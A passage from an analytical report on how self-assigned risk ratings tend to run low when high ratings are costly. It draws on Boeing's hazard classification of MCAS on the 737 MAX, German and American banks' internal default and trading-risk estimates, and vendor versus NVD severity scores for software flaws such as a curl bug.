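Higher categories also require more proof. A manufacturer doesn't have to calculate the probability of a minor failure, but for a hazardous or catastrophic one it normally draws up a fault tree, which combines the probabilities of the component failures that could lead to the event. The design must also ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, however reliable the component. Designers usually meet that rule with duplicate sensors and software that compares their readings.

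The FAA's guidance from 1988, still in force when Boeing designed the MAX, had no separate hazardous category. Manufacturers were already using the four-category version that an expert group had recommended in the early 2000s, but the FAA didn't write it into its regulations until 2024.

A fault's hazard category often depends on how the pilots respond. A fault that is only a nuisance when they correct it within seconds may destroy the aircraft if they don't. A manufacturer that assumes a quick response can therefore justify a lower category without changing the design.

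### Boeing staff acting for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private individuals. Boeing employees check parts of the company's designs against the regulations and approve them on the FAA's behalf. After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how this had worked. According to the panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers.

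The FAA at first let Boeing's delegated staff accept about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, and delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those too.

In terms of the five roles, Boeing held the evidence, set the category, employed the people who approved it and would bear the cost of a high rating. The FAA could contest the category, but it received only a late summary of the hazard assessment, which left out the important assumptions. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff, who had to try to resolve questions within Boeing before taking them to FAA specialists.

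Most aviation authorities use delegation because it gives them expertise they could not otherwise get. The panel thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved, but it concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

### What the software did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted without a command from the pilots when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

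Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It extended the software to low speeds in March 2016, after flight tests had shown unacceptable behaviour near a stall. The tail has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor wrongly gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading continued, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

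On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. On the Ethiopian flight, the difference was 59 degrees. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabiliser, as the emergency procedure required, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. The power seems to have been back on about half a minute before the crash, when MCAS moved the stabiliser once more.

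### Why Boeing chose "major"

Boeing classified the failure as major after its pilots had tried it in a simulator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, described the test in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots responded. It concluded that pilots would readily notice the movement, could return to level flight with the normal controls, and would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued.

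The simulator did not reproduce the sensor fault behind the movement. In flight, a false high reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differ. Boeing's pilots therefore dealt with an easier emergency than the airline crews did. The NTSB compared both accident flights with the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault, and found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. The crew of that earlier flight saved the aircraft, which gives Boeing's assumption some support, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit had recognised the problem.

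According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing allowed pilots one second to recognise the failure and three to react. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing considered manageable. A pilot who took nine seconds would have faced the full 2.5 degrees.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The panel found no studies to support the figure, and a NASA study of working airline pilots had measured much longer response times, even for events the pilots expected. In a related test of how the MAX handled when out of balance, Boeing used three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees a second, or 0.6 degrees. Three seconds at MCAS's own speed would have produced 0.8 degrees.

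After Boeing extended the software in March 2016, pilots tested the failure again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same hazard category. But the panel found no documented safety analysis of the later versions of the software. Boeing had decided that high speed was still the critical case and that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would correct each activation before the next began.

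Two other shortcuts hid the danger of relying on one sensor. In its study of combined failures, Boeing looked only at the worst sensor case, in which one side failed completely and the other gave false readings. That case was already catastrophic before MCAS existed, so Boeing didn't update the study and never examined what a single false reading would do with MCAS installed. The FAA's rules for modified aircraft covered only changed parts and the parts they affected. This left out the sensors, which were unchanged and unaffected by MCAS, even though they affected MCAS.

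A rough calculation suggests that Boeing misjudged the failure's severity rather than its frequency. Airlines had 387 MAX aircraft when regulators grounded the fleet. Even if all of them had flown nonstop since the first entered service in May 2017, they would have logged only about 6 million hours. Two sensors failed in this way in that period. The aircraft actually flew fewer hours, so the true rate was probably higher than one failure in 3 million hours. That is too frequent for a hazardous failure but probably still within the limit for a major one. With only two events, the estimate is very uncertain.

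### What a different label would have required

Boeing rated one MCAS failure as hazardous, in a less common part of the range of speeds and manoeuvres. Boeing met the limit of 1 in 10 million per hour by multiplying the chance of a system failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions. The system could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. The panel thought Boeing had misused the 1 in 1,000 figure, which the FAA had intended for choosing flight tests.

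Boeing could not have used that discount in normal flight. A hazardous rating there would have required the sensor and software together to have a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10 million, which a single sensor probably couldn't meet. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

Boeing's description of MCAS mattered as much as the category. Boeing presented the software as an extension of an existing system, and its engineers didn't regard it as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. The panel believed that FAA specialists would probably have required an issue paper if they had understood the details. An issue paper formally records how a manufacturer will show that an unusual feature meets the rules. That review would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the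 control column. Boeing also didn't test MCAS against the rule on designing cockpit equipment around human error.

Boeing removed MCAS from the draft crew manual in early 2016, so the FAA board that set pilot training requirements did not fully understand the software and could not judge what pilots needed to learn. The FAA had already asked whether the MAX's many small changes together called for more than "level B" training, which pilots can complete without a simulator. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for counting them together, and the FAA accepted this in January 2016. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it knew much more about MCAS and required simulator training.

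### Motive and explanation

The clearest evidence of a financial motive concerns how Boeing described MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites internal Boeing records from June 2013. It concludes that Boeing deliberately tried to keep MCAS from being defined as a new function, to avoid higher costs and a "greater certification and pilot training impact". Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. That discount is a clear example of K, the cost of obligations.

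On 30 March 2016, hours after the MAX's senior managers had approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The timing alone doesn't prove that Boeing planned to hide the change. But in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged.

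The claim that cost also influenced the choice of "major" is an inference. The strongest evidence for it is a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA about this result. In 2015 and 2016, Boeing engineers and one of the employees who acted for the FAA questioned the single sensor, the effect of false readings and pilots' ability to counter repeated activations. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not investigate these concerns thoroughly, and nobody passed them to the FAA because no rule required it.

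Boeing says it used the same assumptions about pilots on all its models and took them from FAA guidance. It told the NTSB that the simulator test was meant to show how pilots would respond to the movement, whatever caused it. This is a plausible account of an honest mistake. When the chief project engineer approved MCAS, he didn't know that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly, which suggests poor communication rather than a calculated decision, at least on his part.

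Even an honest mistake can be under-rating, because whether a hazard is under-rated depends on the evidence available at the time. By the spring of 2016, Boeing had received a warning from its own test pilot and had made the system much more powerful. The hazard category was probably too low from then on, whatever the motive.

Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that they had followed the rules for treating the MAX as a modified 737, though it questioned compliance on several other points. The House committee's staff replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. The NTSB also blamed the FAA's guidance, which let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly but didn't explain how to account for several alerts at once.

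The FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among its safety issues. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once for each high reading. The episode also weakened the FAA's standing abroad. In its *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*, the UK CAA said it would draw its own conclusions about the redesigned aircraft.

### Delegation since the crashes

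Taking work back from the manufacturer doesn't guarantee a stricter decision. In February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected Boeing's plan to remove copper foil that protected the wings of another airliner, the 787, from lightning. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. By then Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil, and one FAA official told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that this had put great pressure on managers to approve the change. The FAA's head of aviation safety saw nothing wrong with building the wings first, since Boeing would have borne the loss if the FAA had refused.

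Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates approval of an airliner's critical features, except for routine tasks. Under the Act, a feature is critical if its failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. A manufacturer that mistakenly rates a failure as major might therefore avoid the check, unless the FAA questions the rating.

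Another part of the Act closes much of that gap by requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, and to describe it in the manuals. This requirement would have applied to MCAS whatever its category. The Act also prohibits managers from interfering with delegated staff and protects those staff's right to speak directly to the FAA. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities for retaliation against them.

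The FAA still delegates authority to Boeing, and in May 2025 it renewed that authority for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA had taken over issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that a newly built aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly, but inspectors do not reassess the failure categories behind the design.

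## How banks rate the risk of their own loans

Bank supervisors can compare banks' risk estimates with thousands of defaults (failures to repay as agreed), whereas investigators had only two crashes to compare with Boeing's rating of MCAS. A large bank may estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within the next year. The higher the estimate, the more capital the bank must hold. A year later, the supervisor can see which borrowers defaulted, so researchers can measure under-rating directly.

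### How an estimate becomes a capital requirement

Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. Banks generally try to use less of it because it costs them more than borrowed money. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international rules on how much capital banks need, and countries turn these rules into law.

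The rules give each loan a risk weight, a percentage meant to rise with the risk of loss. In a simplified calculation with an 8 per cent capital requirement, a bank needs €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan weighted at 100 per cent, and €4 million if the weight is 50 per cent.

Under the standard approach, the rules set a loan's risk weight, and a company without a credit rating normally gets 100 per cent whether it is sound or struggling. Since 2007, banks have been able to use their own default estimates instead, if a supervisor approves their models. The bank then has the evidence, makes the estimate and must hold more capital if the estimate is high. The supervisor can challenge the model but doesn't rate each borrower.

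K is the cost of extra capital in the expected-cost rule. It is close to zero for a loan whose risk weight the rules fix, and highest for a bank that is short of capital, so researchers can check whether banks' risk estimates fall as K rises.

### German banks under two sets of rules

German supervisors approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's own estimates determined its capital requirement for some loans but not for others. The bank had to report estimates for both. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses this overlap to study 45 banks from 2008 to 2012. The data cover corporate loans of at least €1.5 million, with each loan counted once per year.

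| | Estimate determines capital | Estimate doesn't yet affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Loans observed | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks' risk estimates were slightly too high where they didn't affect capital and about a third too low where they did. The estimates that affected capital were too low in every year, through both recession and recovery.

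Because the banks might have moved different kinds of loan to the new rules first, Behn and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from two of the banks at once, with one loan under each set of rules. Both banks were estimating the same thing, because loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. For the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower where it determined how much capital the bank had to hold. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences between banks. Honest disagreement wouldn't consistently make estimates lower wherever a low estimate saved the bank money.

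For a typical loan, correcting that gap would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. In a rougher calculation using actual default rates, Behn and colleagues put the total shortfall at €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent of the capital then required for the unsecured part of the loans.

Most of that shortfall comes from the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates. Banks put the average probability of default for these loans at 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent defaulted. Some of this difference may be due to random error, because sorting loans by estimate puts random underestimates at the bottom. But random error would also make the highest estimates look too high, and even those were slightly too low. Random error may therefore inflate the €34.7 billion, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

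Another innocent explanation is that a firm borrows from whichever bank considers it least risky. That bank's estimate would then tend to be too low even if nobody had deliberately lowered it. But a bank that believed a loan was safer should charge less for it, and the banks charged more on the loans with the lower estimates, even to the same firm in the same year. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the extra risk. That conclusion is less certain than the finding that the banks underestimated risk, because the researchers had to infer interest rates from other records for a small part of the sample, and rates reflect more than the risk of default.

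Estimates for existing loans didn't fall noticeably when the loans moved to the new rules. But by 2010, the underestimate was about one percentage point larger for model-based loans granted in the year after the rules began than for those granted the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to include unfavourable impressions of a borrower in their models, and don't allege fraud. Supervisors would have struggled to notice the underestimates, because they examined the models one at a time and didn't see the interest rates.

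### Several banks, one borrower

Large companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that share one loan. American regulators collect each large bank's estimate of the chance that the shared loan will default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these records to compare 15 banks, some of them foreign, on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured how far each bank's estimates were from the syndicate's median. One bank's estimates averaged 25 per cent below the median, and another's averaged 69 per cent above it.

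Banks can disagree this much without acting in their own interest. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, found that nine large American banks gave widely different estimates for the same loans, but only a few were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link such differences to the banks' credit models, incentives and private information.

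Plosser and Santos therefore tested whether banks that needed capital gave lower default estimates. They measured capital by the Tier 1 ratio, a bank's core capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets. When the ratio was one percentage point lower, the default estimate was 0.07 percentage points lower on average, a tenth of the median estimate of 0.7 per cent. Across whole portfolios, the gap between low-capital and high-capital banks was as large as one percentage point.

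A bank can reduce the capital it must hold by lowering its estimate of a loan's probability of default. Cutting the estimate from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent reduces a typical loan's risk weight from about 90 to 75 per cent. At an 8 per cent capital requirement, the bank can then hold €1.2 million less capital against a €100 million loan.

Plosser and Santos considered several other explanations:

- **Attitude to risk.** A bold bank might hold little capital and also see little danger in its loans. But when they compared each bank with itself over time, its estimates were still lower when its capital was lower.
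- **Choosiness.** A bank short of capital might join only the loans it considers unusually safe. The link held, however, among the lead banks on new loans, which have other reasons to take part, such as fees and their relationship with the borrower.
- **Better information.** A bank that knows its borrowers well should give estimates that closely match the interest rates it sets. The estimates of low-capital banks matched their rates less closely, though this test covers only eight banks.

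The link was also weaker for loans to publicly traded companies, where banks have less room for judgement because more information is public.

These comparisons show bias relative to other banks, but not whose estimate was right. If all 15 banks had lowered their estimates equally, the median would have fallen too, and the comparisons would have shown no bias. The German data include actual defaults, which help show whether the estimates were accurate.

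The two studies disagree about which borrowers' risk banks underestimate most. Behn and colleagues found the largest proportional underestimates among apparently safe borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks lowered their estimates by more percentage points on risky loans, where a bank needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Both papers present their result as a sign that banks respond to the incentive to save capital. That theory can explain either pattern, so neither is strong evidence for it.

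### Daily checks on trading risk

Banks also estimate the risk of the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. A common measure is value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A bank that reports a higher figure must hold more capital. A day with a loss above the figure is called an exception, and a bank that estimates its risk accurately should average about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. Taking bigger risks should raise the reported figure but not the number of exceptions, so researchers can tell whether a bank is under-rating its risk or just taking more of it.

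*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 16 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013, with 497 quarterly observations. The banks' figures were too cautious in calm years and much too low in the financial crisis of 2007–09. They averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–06 and 0.15 in 2010–13, but 1.52 in the crisis. The average over the whole period was 0.54, which looks accurate because the two errors offset each other.

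The crisis surprised many banks, so the researchers compared each bank with its own average and allowed for conditions common to all banks in each quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the increase was 4.35. Begley and colleagues estimate, under simplifying assumptions, that a bank with equity one standard deviation lower reported a risk figure about 20 per cent too low.

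A bank with a poor model could still have lost capital in the same months that its losses exceeded its risk figures, without intending to under-report. To address this, the researchers used a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year faces no special scrutiny, but a fifth brings closer supervision and usually a higher capital charge. A bank below the threshold therefore has a strong reason to be careful, while one already likely to cross it has less to lose from further exceptions. The quality of banks' models shouldn't change suddenly there.

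Banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. But the higher group contains only 24 observations, most of them probably from the crisis, since exceptions were rare in other years. A bank with a persistently bad model would also tend to stay in that group. The threshold result fits the incentive explanation, but the link with falling equity is better evidence for it.

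A bank can lower its risk figure without falsifying anything. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little equity chose less conservative modelling methods. Their study covered choices such as the simulation method and how much past data to use.

### The case for banks' own models

Fixed weights prevent a bank from understating its risk estimates, but they ignore differences between borrowers. Suppose a bank can lend €100 million to a sound company or to a shaky one that pays more interest. If both loans need €8 million of capital, the bank may prefer the shaky company. Critics raised this problem soon after the first Basel rules of 1988. The standard approach can use ratings from bond rating agencies, but only 0.1 per cent of the companies in the German sample had such a rating.

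To rate a company, a bank's own model can use the company's accounts and bank staff's judgement of its managers and competitors. In Germany, models that supervisors had approved were better than those still awaiting approval at distinguishing future defaulters from other borrowers. A bank can rank its borrowers well by risk but still underestimate that risk overall.

The model-based rules also had some of their intended effect. Banks that adopted them increased lending by about 9 per cent relative to other banks, especially to firms with low estimated risk. Behn and colleagues did not determine whether the benefits of this lending outweighed the drawbacks of thinner capital. They doubt that having supervisors write the models would solve the problem, because banks would still adapt to any formula that determined their capital.

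### A limit on the savings

In 2017 the Basel Committee kept banks' models but limited how much capital they could save. Its "output floor" requires a bank to use the larger of two totals:

risk-weighted assets = max(model total, 0.725 × standard total)

If a bank's assets come to €100 billion under the standard calculation and €50 billion under its models, it has to use €72.5 billion. At 8 per cent, its capital requirement is €5.8 billion instead of €4 billion.

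Once a bank is at the floor, lowering its default estimates further doesn't reduce the capital it must hold, so K is zero. A bank whose model total is above the floor still gains by shading its estimates down. The floor also raises the capital requirement of a bank whose loans really are safe. It partly restores the old incentive to prefer risky borrowers for any bank at the floor. European banks have objected to the cost. Eurofi's *Global and EU implementation of Basel III* says the full Basel package could raise capital requirements by 10 to 15 per cent for some of them.

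In 2026 the floor applies in the European Union, where the new rules took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Regnology, a supplier of regulatory software. The EU is phasing it in, so banks there do not yet face the full 72.5 per cent. Australia, Canada, China and Japan have also moved ahead with the Basel package, Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework* notes. Britain has published its final rules, but its floor starts on 1 January 2027 and reaches the full level in 2030, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*. American regulators issued new proposals for consultation on 19 March 2026, Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* reports.

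### Hazards with too few outcomes

The banking studies give good reason to expect that self-assigned ratings of other hazards will also be lower when high ratings bring burdensome obligations. The effect appeared even though supervisors had approved the models and later defaults or losses could expose the errors. A rater who expects no such checks has less to fear from assigning a low rating. The size of the effect in banking can't be applied to other hazards, because it depends on how burdensome a high rating is and how much discretion the rater has.

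Comparing estimates with outcomes is another check that works for bank loans but not for rare industrial disasters. If 100,000 borrowers each have an estimated 1.8 per cent chance of default in a year, a supervisor expects 1,800 defaults a year. If 2,600 default year after year, the estimates are almost certainly too low. Suppose the operators of 100 industrial plants put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 for each plant, but the true chance could be 1 in 5,000. The chance of no disaster at any plant over ten years is about 90 per cent if the operators are right and 82 per cent if the true chance is 1 in 5,000, so a clean record is almost no evidence of which figure is correct.

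Comparing raters is more promising because it doesn't require a disaster. An independent body could give the same evidence to several assessors, only some of whom would be worse off if the rating were high, and check whether those assessors gave lower ratings. As with the syndicated loans, this would reveal a relative bias without showing which rating was correct. The owner of the hazard would also have to share the evidence with more than one rater.

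## Software flaws scored by vendors and by outsiders

Anyone can compare severity scores for software security flaws, much as American regulators can compare several banks' estimates for one shared loan. Many flaws have two public scores from 0 to 10, one from the company or project that wrote the software and one from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. The scores often differ. They measure how serious a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it, so later attacks can't settle which score was right the way defaults can for loans.

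### How a flaw gets its scores

Each publicly listed flaw has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the list, and 458 issuers were authorised to assign CVE numbers by mid-2025. Most are vendors covering their own products, but researchers, open-source projects and emergency response teams also issue them. Issuers can choose to add a severity score. Until 2026, NVD analysts aimed to score every flaw themselves, even if the issuer had already done so.

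Vendors and outsiders normally use the same system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned by FIRST, another American non-profit. In version 3.1, the rater answers eight questions.

| Input | What the rater decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | how close an attacker has to be | network, adjacent, local, physical |
| Attack complexity | whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | low, high |
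| Privileges required | what access the attacker needs beforehand | none, low, high |
| User interaction | whether somebody else has to do something | none, required |
| Scope | whether the harm reaches beyond the flawed component's own security limits | unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality | harm to the secrecy of data | none, low, high |
| Integrity | harm to the accuracy of data | none, low, high |
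| Availability | harm to the working of the service | none, low, high |

A formula turns the answers into a base score. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. Raters publish their answers with the score, so a critic can see which answer to dispute.

The base score is supposed to hold for every user. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the software's producer should assume the worst about where people run it, and users should then adjust the score to their own systems. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 196 people who use CVSS at work, only 55 per cent of whom used the optional scores meant for such adjustments.

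### One bug at 9.8 and at 3.3

CVE-2020-19909 is a bug in curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Users can tell curl how long to wait before it retries a failed transfer. If they asked for an extremely long wait, the number became too large for the program to hold, and curl could retry within seconds.

In August 2023, NVD analysts scored this bug 9.8. They judged that anyone could exploit it over the network, without an account or another person's help, and seriously harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. They later changed their ratings on five of the eight CVSS metrics, and the score fell to 3.3. The middle rows of this table show the effect of those changes on the score, one step at a time, using the CVSS formula.

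| Answers | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| NVD's first answers | 9.8 | critical |
| attack vector changed from network to local | 8.4 | high |
| privileges required also changed from none to low | 7.8 | high |
| harm also reduced to a slight loss of availability | 3.3 | low |

Changing the answer on whether an attacker must already have local access is enough to take the bug out of the critical level. The answers about harm affect the score even more. If the analysts had changed only those, it would have dropped from 9.8 to 5.3, which is medium.

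Most disagreements over CVSS scores probably come from the inputs people choose rather than from the formula. *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, a NIST report, found that the formula's scores were on average only 0.13 points from the nearest scoring system that fully matched the recorded views of CVSS's own experts. That doesn't prove the experts were right about severity.

### Assessors with nothing at stake

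Knowing how much assessors disagree when they have no product to protect helps in judging whether self-interest explains a gap between two scores. Wunder and colleagues asked each participant to score four flaws. The participants had used CVSS for an average of six and a half years.

Participants disagreed even about common flaws. The official examples count a visitor who merely opens an affected web page as taking part in the attack, and 58 per cent of participants agreed. Their answers scored 0.02 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. On scope, they split roughly 60 to 40 for every flaw the researchers analysed. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, and about 30 per cent of participants had never read the official documentation.

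Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of the same flaws again, and 68 per cent gave at least one a different severity level. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed level, 27 going up and 24 going down. The researchers had picked flaws and questions that experts found troublesome, so these figures probably overstate everyday disagreement. Still, vendors' incentives cannot explain why people disagree with their own earlier ratings. Evidence of vendor bias must therefore show that vendors' scores lean consistently in one direction.

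### Vendors against the NVD

In *Who to Trust?*, VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined 120,000 scored flaws. Almost 25,000 had scores from both NIST and a vendor, and about 14,000 of those pairs (56 per cent) conflicted. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) covered all types of issuer up to January 2025. The two scores differed for 26,931 of the 43,997 flaws (61 per cent) in its main analysis.

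Issuers vary widely in how closely their scores match the NVD's. Oracle, a software company, differed from the NVD on only five individual answers across 335 flaws. VulDB differed from the NVD about harm to confidentiality in 82 per cent of 4,742 flaws. VulDB catalogues flaws in other companies' products, so an urge to protect its own products can't explain the disagreement.

It is harder to establish whether vendors score flaws higher or lower than the NVD. Zhang and colleagues report that when vendors disagree with the NVD, they tend to score about 1.2 points higher, but the study's own regression doesn't support this. The model starts about 1.5 points below the NVD's score and adds 1.2 points if the scorer is a vendor, which puts a typical vendor about 0.3 points below the NVD. The other factors in the model barely change that. An earlier study of a handful of issuers, by Coutinho and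 colleagues, also found that the NVD generally scored higher. Zhang and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, but their figures seem to agree with it.

A gap of 0.3 points could equally well be explained by vendors slightly under-rating flaws or by the NVD over-rating them, since its policy is to assume the worst when information is missing. There is a little evidence that the NVD over-rates. The issuer's score rises relative to the NVD's as a flaw's public description gets longer, as one would expect if NVD analysts were filling gaps with pessimistic guesses. But a hundred extra words shift the difference by only about 0.2 points, and the whole model explains 12 per cent of the variation.

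Matching scores can also be misleading, because one party may have relied on the other's work. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the odds of a vendor and the NVD disagreeing are nearly three times as high when the vendor publishes first. Vendors who score second may adopt the NVD's answers, much as the asteroid centres compared results before announcing theirs. NVD analysts also read vendors' explanations and sometimes reach the same score as a result.

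Two raters can reach the same number for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues asked two analysts who had tested a flaw in runC, a tool for running programs in isolated containers, to score it. Under the CVSS formula, the analysts' answers give 7.7, and so do those of the software company Red Hat. But Red Hat rated the attack as complex and requiring no privileges, while the analysts rated it as simple and requiring high privileges. The NVD's answers give 8.6. None of the four published sets of answers, including the NVD's, matched the analysts' on privileges, so neither the vendors' scores nor the outside score can be assumed correct.

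### What curl's developers knew

Somebody reported the bug to the curl team as a security problem on 27 July 2019. The team decided it was an ordinary bug, fixed it two days later and released the fix that September. Four years later an unknown person obtained a CVE number for it. curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* dates the entry to 22 August 2023 and says the team heard about it three days later.

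Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, protested in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023). He pointed out that the NVD entry linked to his fix, so its analysts could have read the code. By then other websites were repeating the 9.8 score.

In *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023), Stenberg quotes the NVD's reply. Its staff said that information had been "particularly sparse" when they scored the bug, and that their policy in such cases is "to represent the worst-case scenario". They now proposed a score of 3.3, citing Reddit discussions in which, as far as Stenberg knew, no curl developer had taken part. MITRE marked the entry as disputed but refused to delete it because it considered the bug a real weakness that could disrupt a service. Stenberg still maintains that the bug was never a security problem, and so considers even 3.3 too high.

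The curl case supports relying on the owner's knowledge, since the developers understood what the code did and the NVD moved most of the way towards their view once it looked again. But curl is open source, so anyone could check what Stenberg said. If a vendor keeps its code secret, outsiders have to take much of its explanation on trust, and the vendor's reasons for wanting a low score matter more. A reader replying to Stenberg defended letting outsiders file entries, arguing that if only the makers could do so, some would hide flaws.

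Zhang and colleagues interviewed the NVD and several issuers, and the interviews support the idea that owners know more. Issuers may have internal details that NVD analysts never see, and the analysts may lack a working test of the flaw. One issuer suggested trusting issuers' scores because the NVD handles too many flaws to examine each one deeply. That argument is reasonable, though the issuer has a stake in whose scores are trusted. If a vendor published the facts behind each answer, outsiders could check a low score without guessing.

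The NVD doesn't sell the software, but it has incentives too. People may blame it for scoring a flaw too low, while developers and users deal with the alarm when it scores one too high. It is in a similar position to the official in the expected-cost model who is blamed only for misses. Stenberg made the same complaint about the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also adds scores to CVE entries.

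By late 2024 curl had become an issuer, and it rated its flaws on four severity levels instead of using CVSS. *CVSS is dead to us* describes how Stenberg's team rated CVE-2024-11053 low and CISA scored it 9.1. heise's *Vulnerability assessment* explains that CISA can add scores without consulting the issuer. Stenberg asked CISA to reduce the score to 5.3, and within ninety minutes CISA had lowered it to 3.4. The speed of the correction suggests that the first score was careless, but it also shows that CISA would listen to the software's owner.

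Stenberg's broader objection is that curl runs in more than twenty billion installations, and no single number can describe a flaw's severity in all of them. Zhang and colleagues accept that some differences between scores are correct for this reason. A company that distributes curl or similar software with extra protection switched on may rightly give a flaw a lower score than the original developers do.

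### Deadlines that depend on the score

FIRST says that CVSS measures severity and that organisations shouldn't use it alone to rank threats. In practice, a high score often creates work. Some compliance schemes require immediate repairs above a certain score, according to eSecurity Planet's *CVSS scores can be misleading*. Security scanners also raise alerts based on the score, and Stenberg has heard of contracts that give people a fixed number of business days to deal with those alerts.

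If a contract set a deadline for every flaw scored 9.0 or above, the first NVD score for the curl bug would have triggered it. Changing only the attack vector from network to local would have brought the score below 9.0 and removed the deadline, even though the other seven answers still described a severe flaw.

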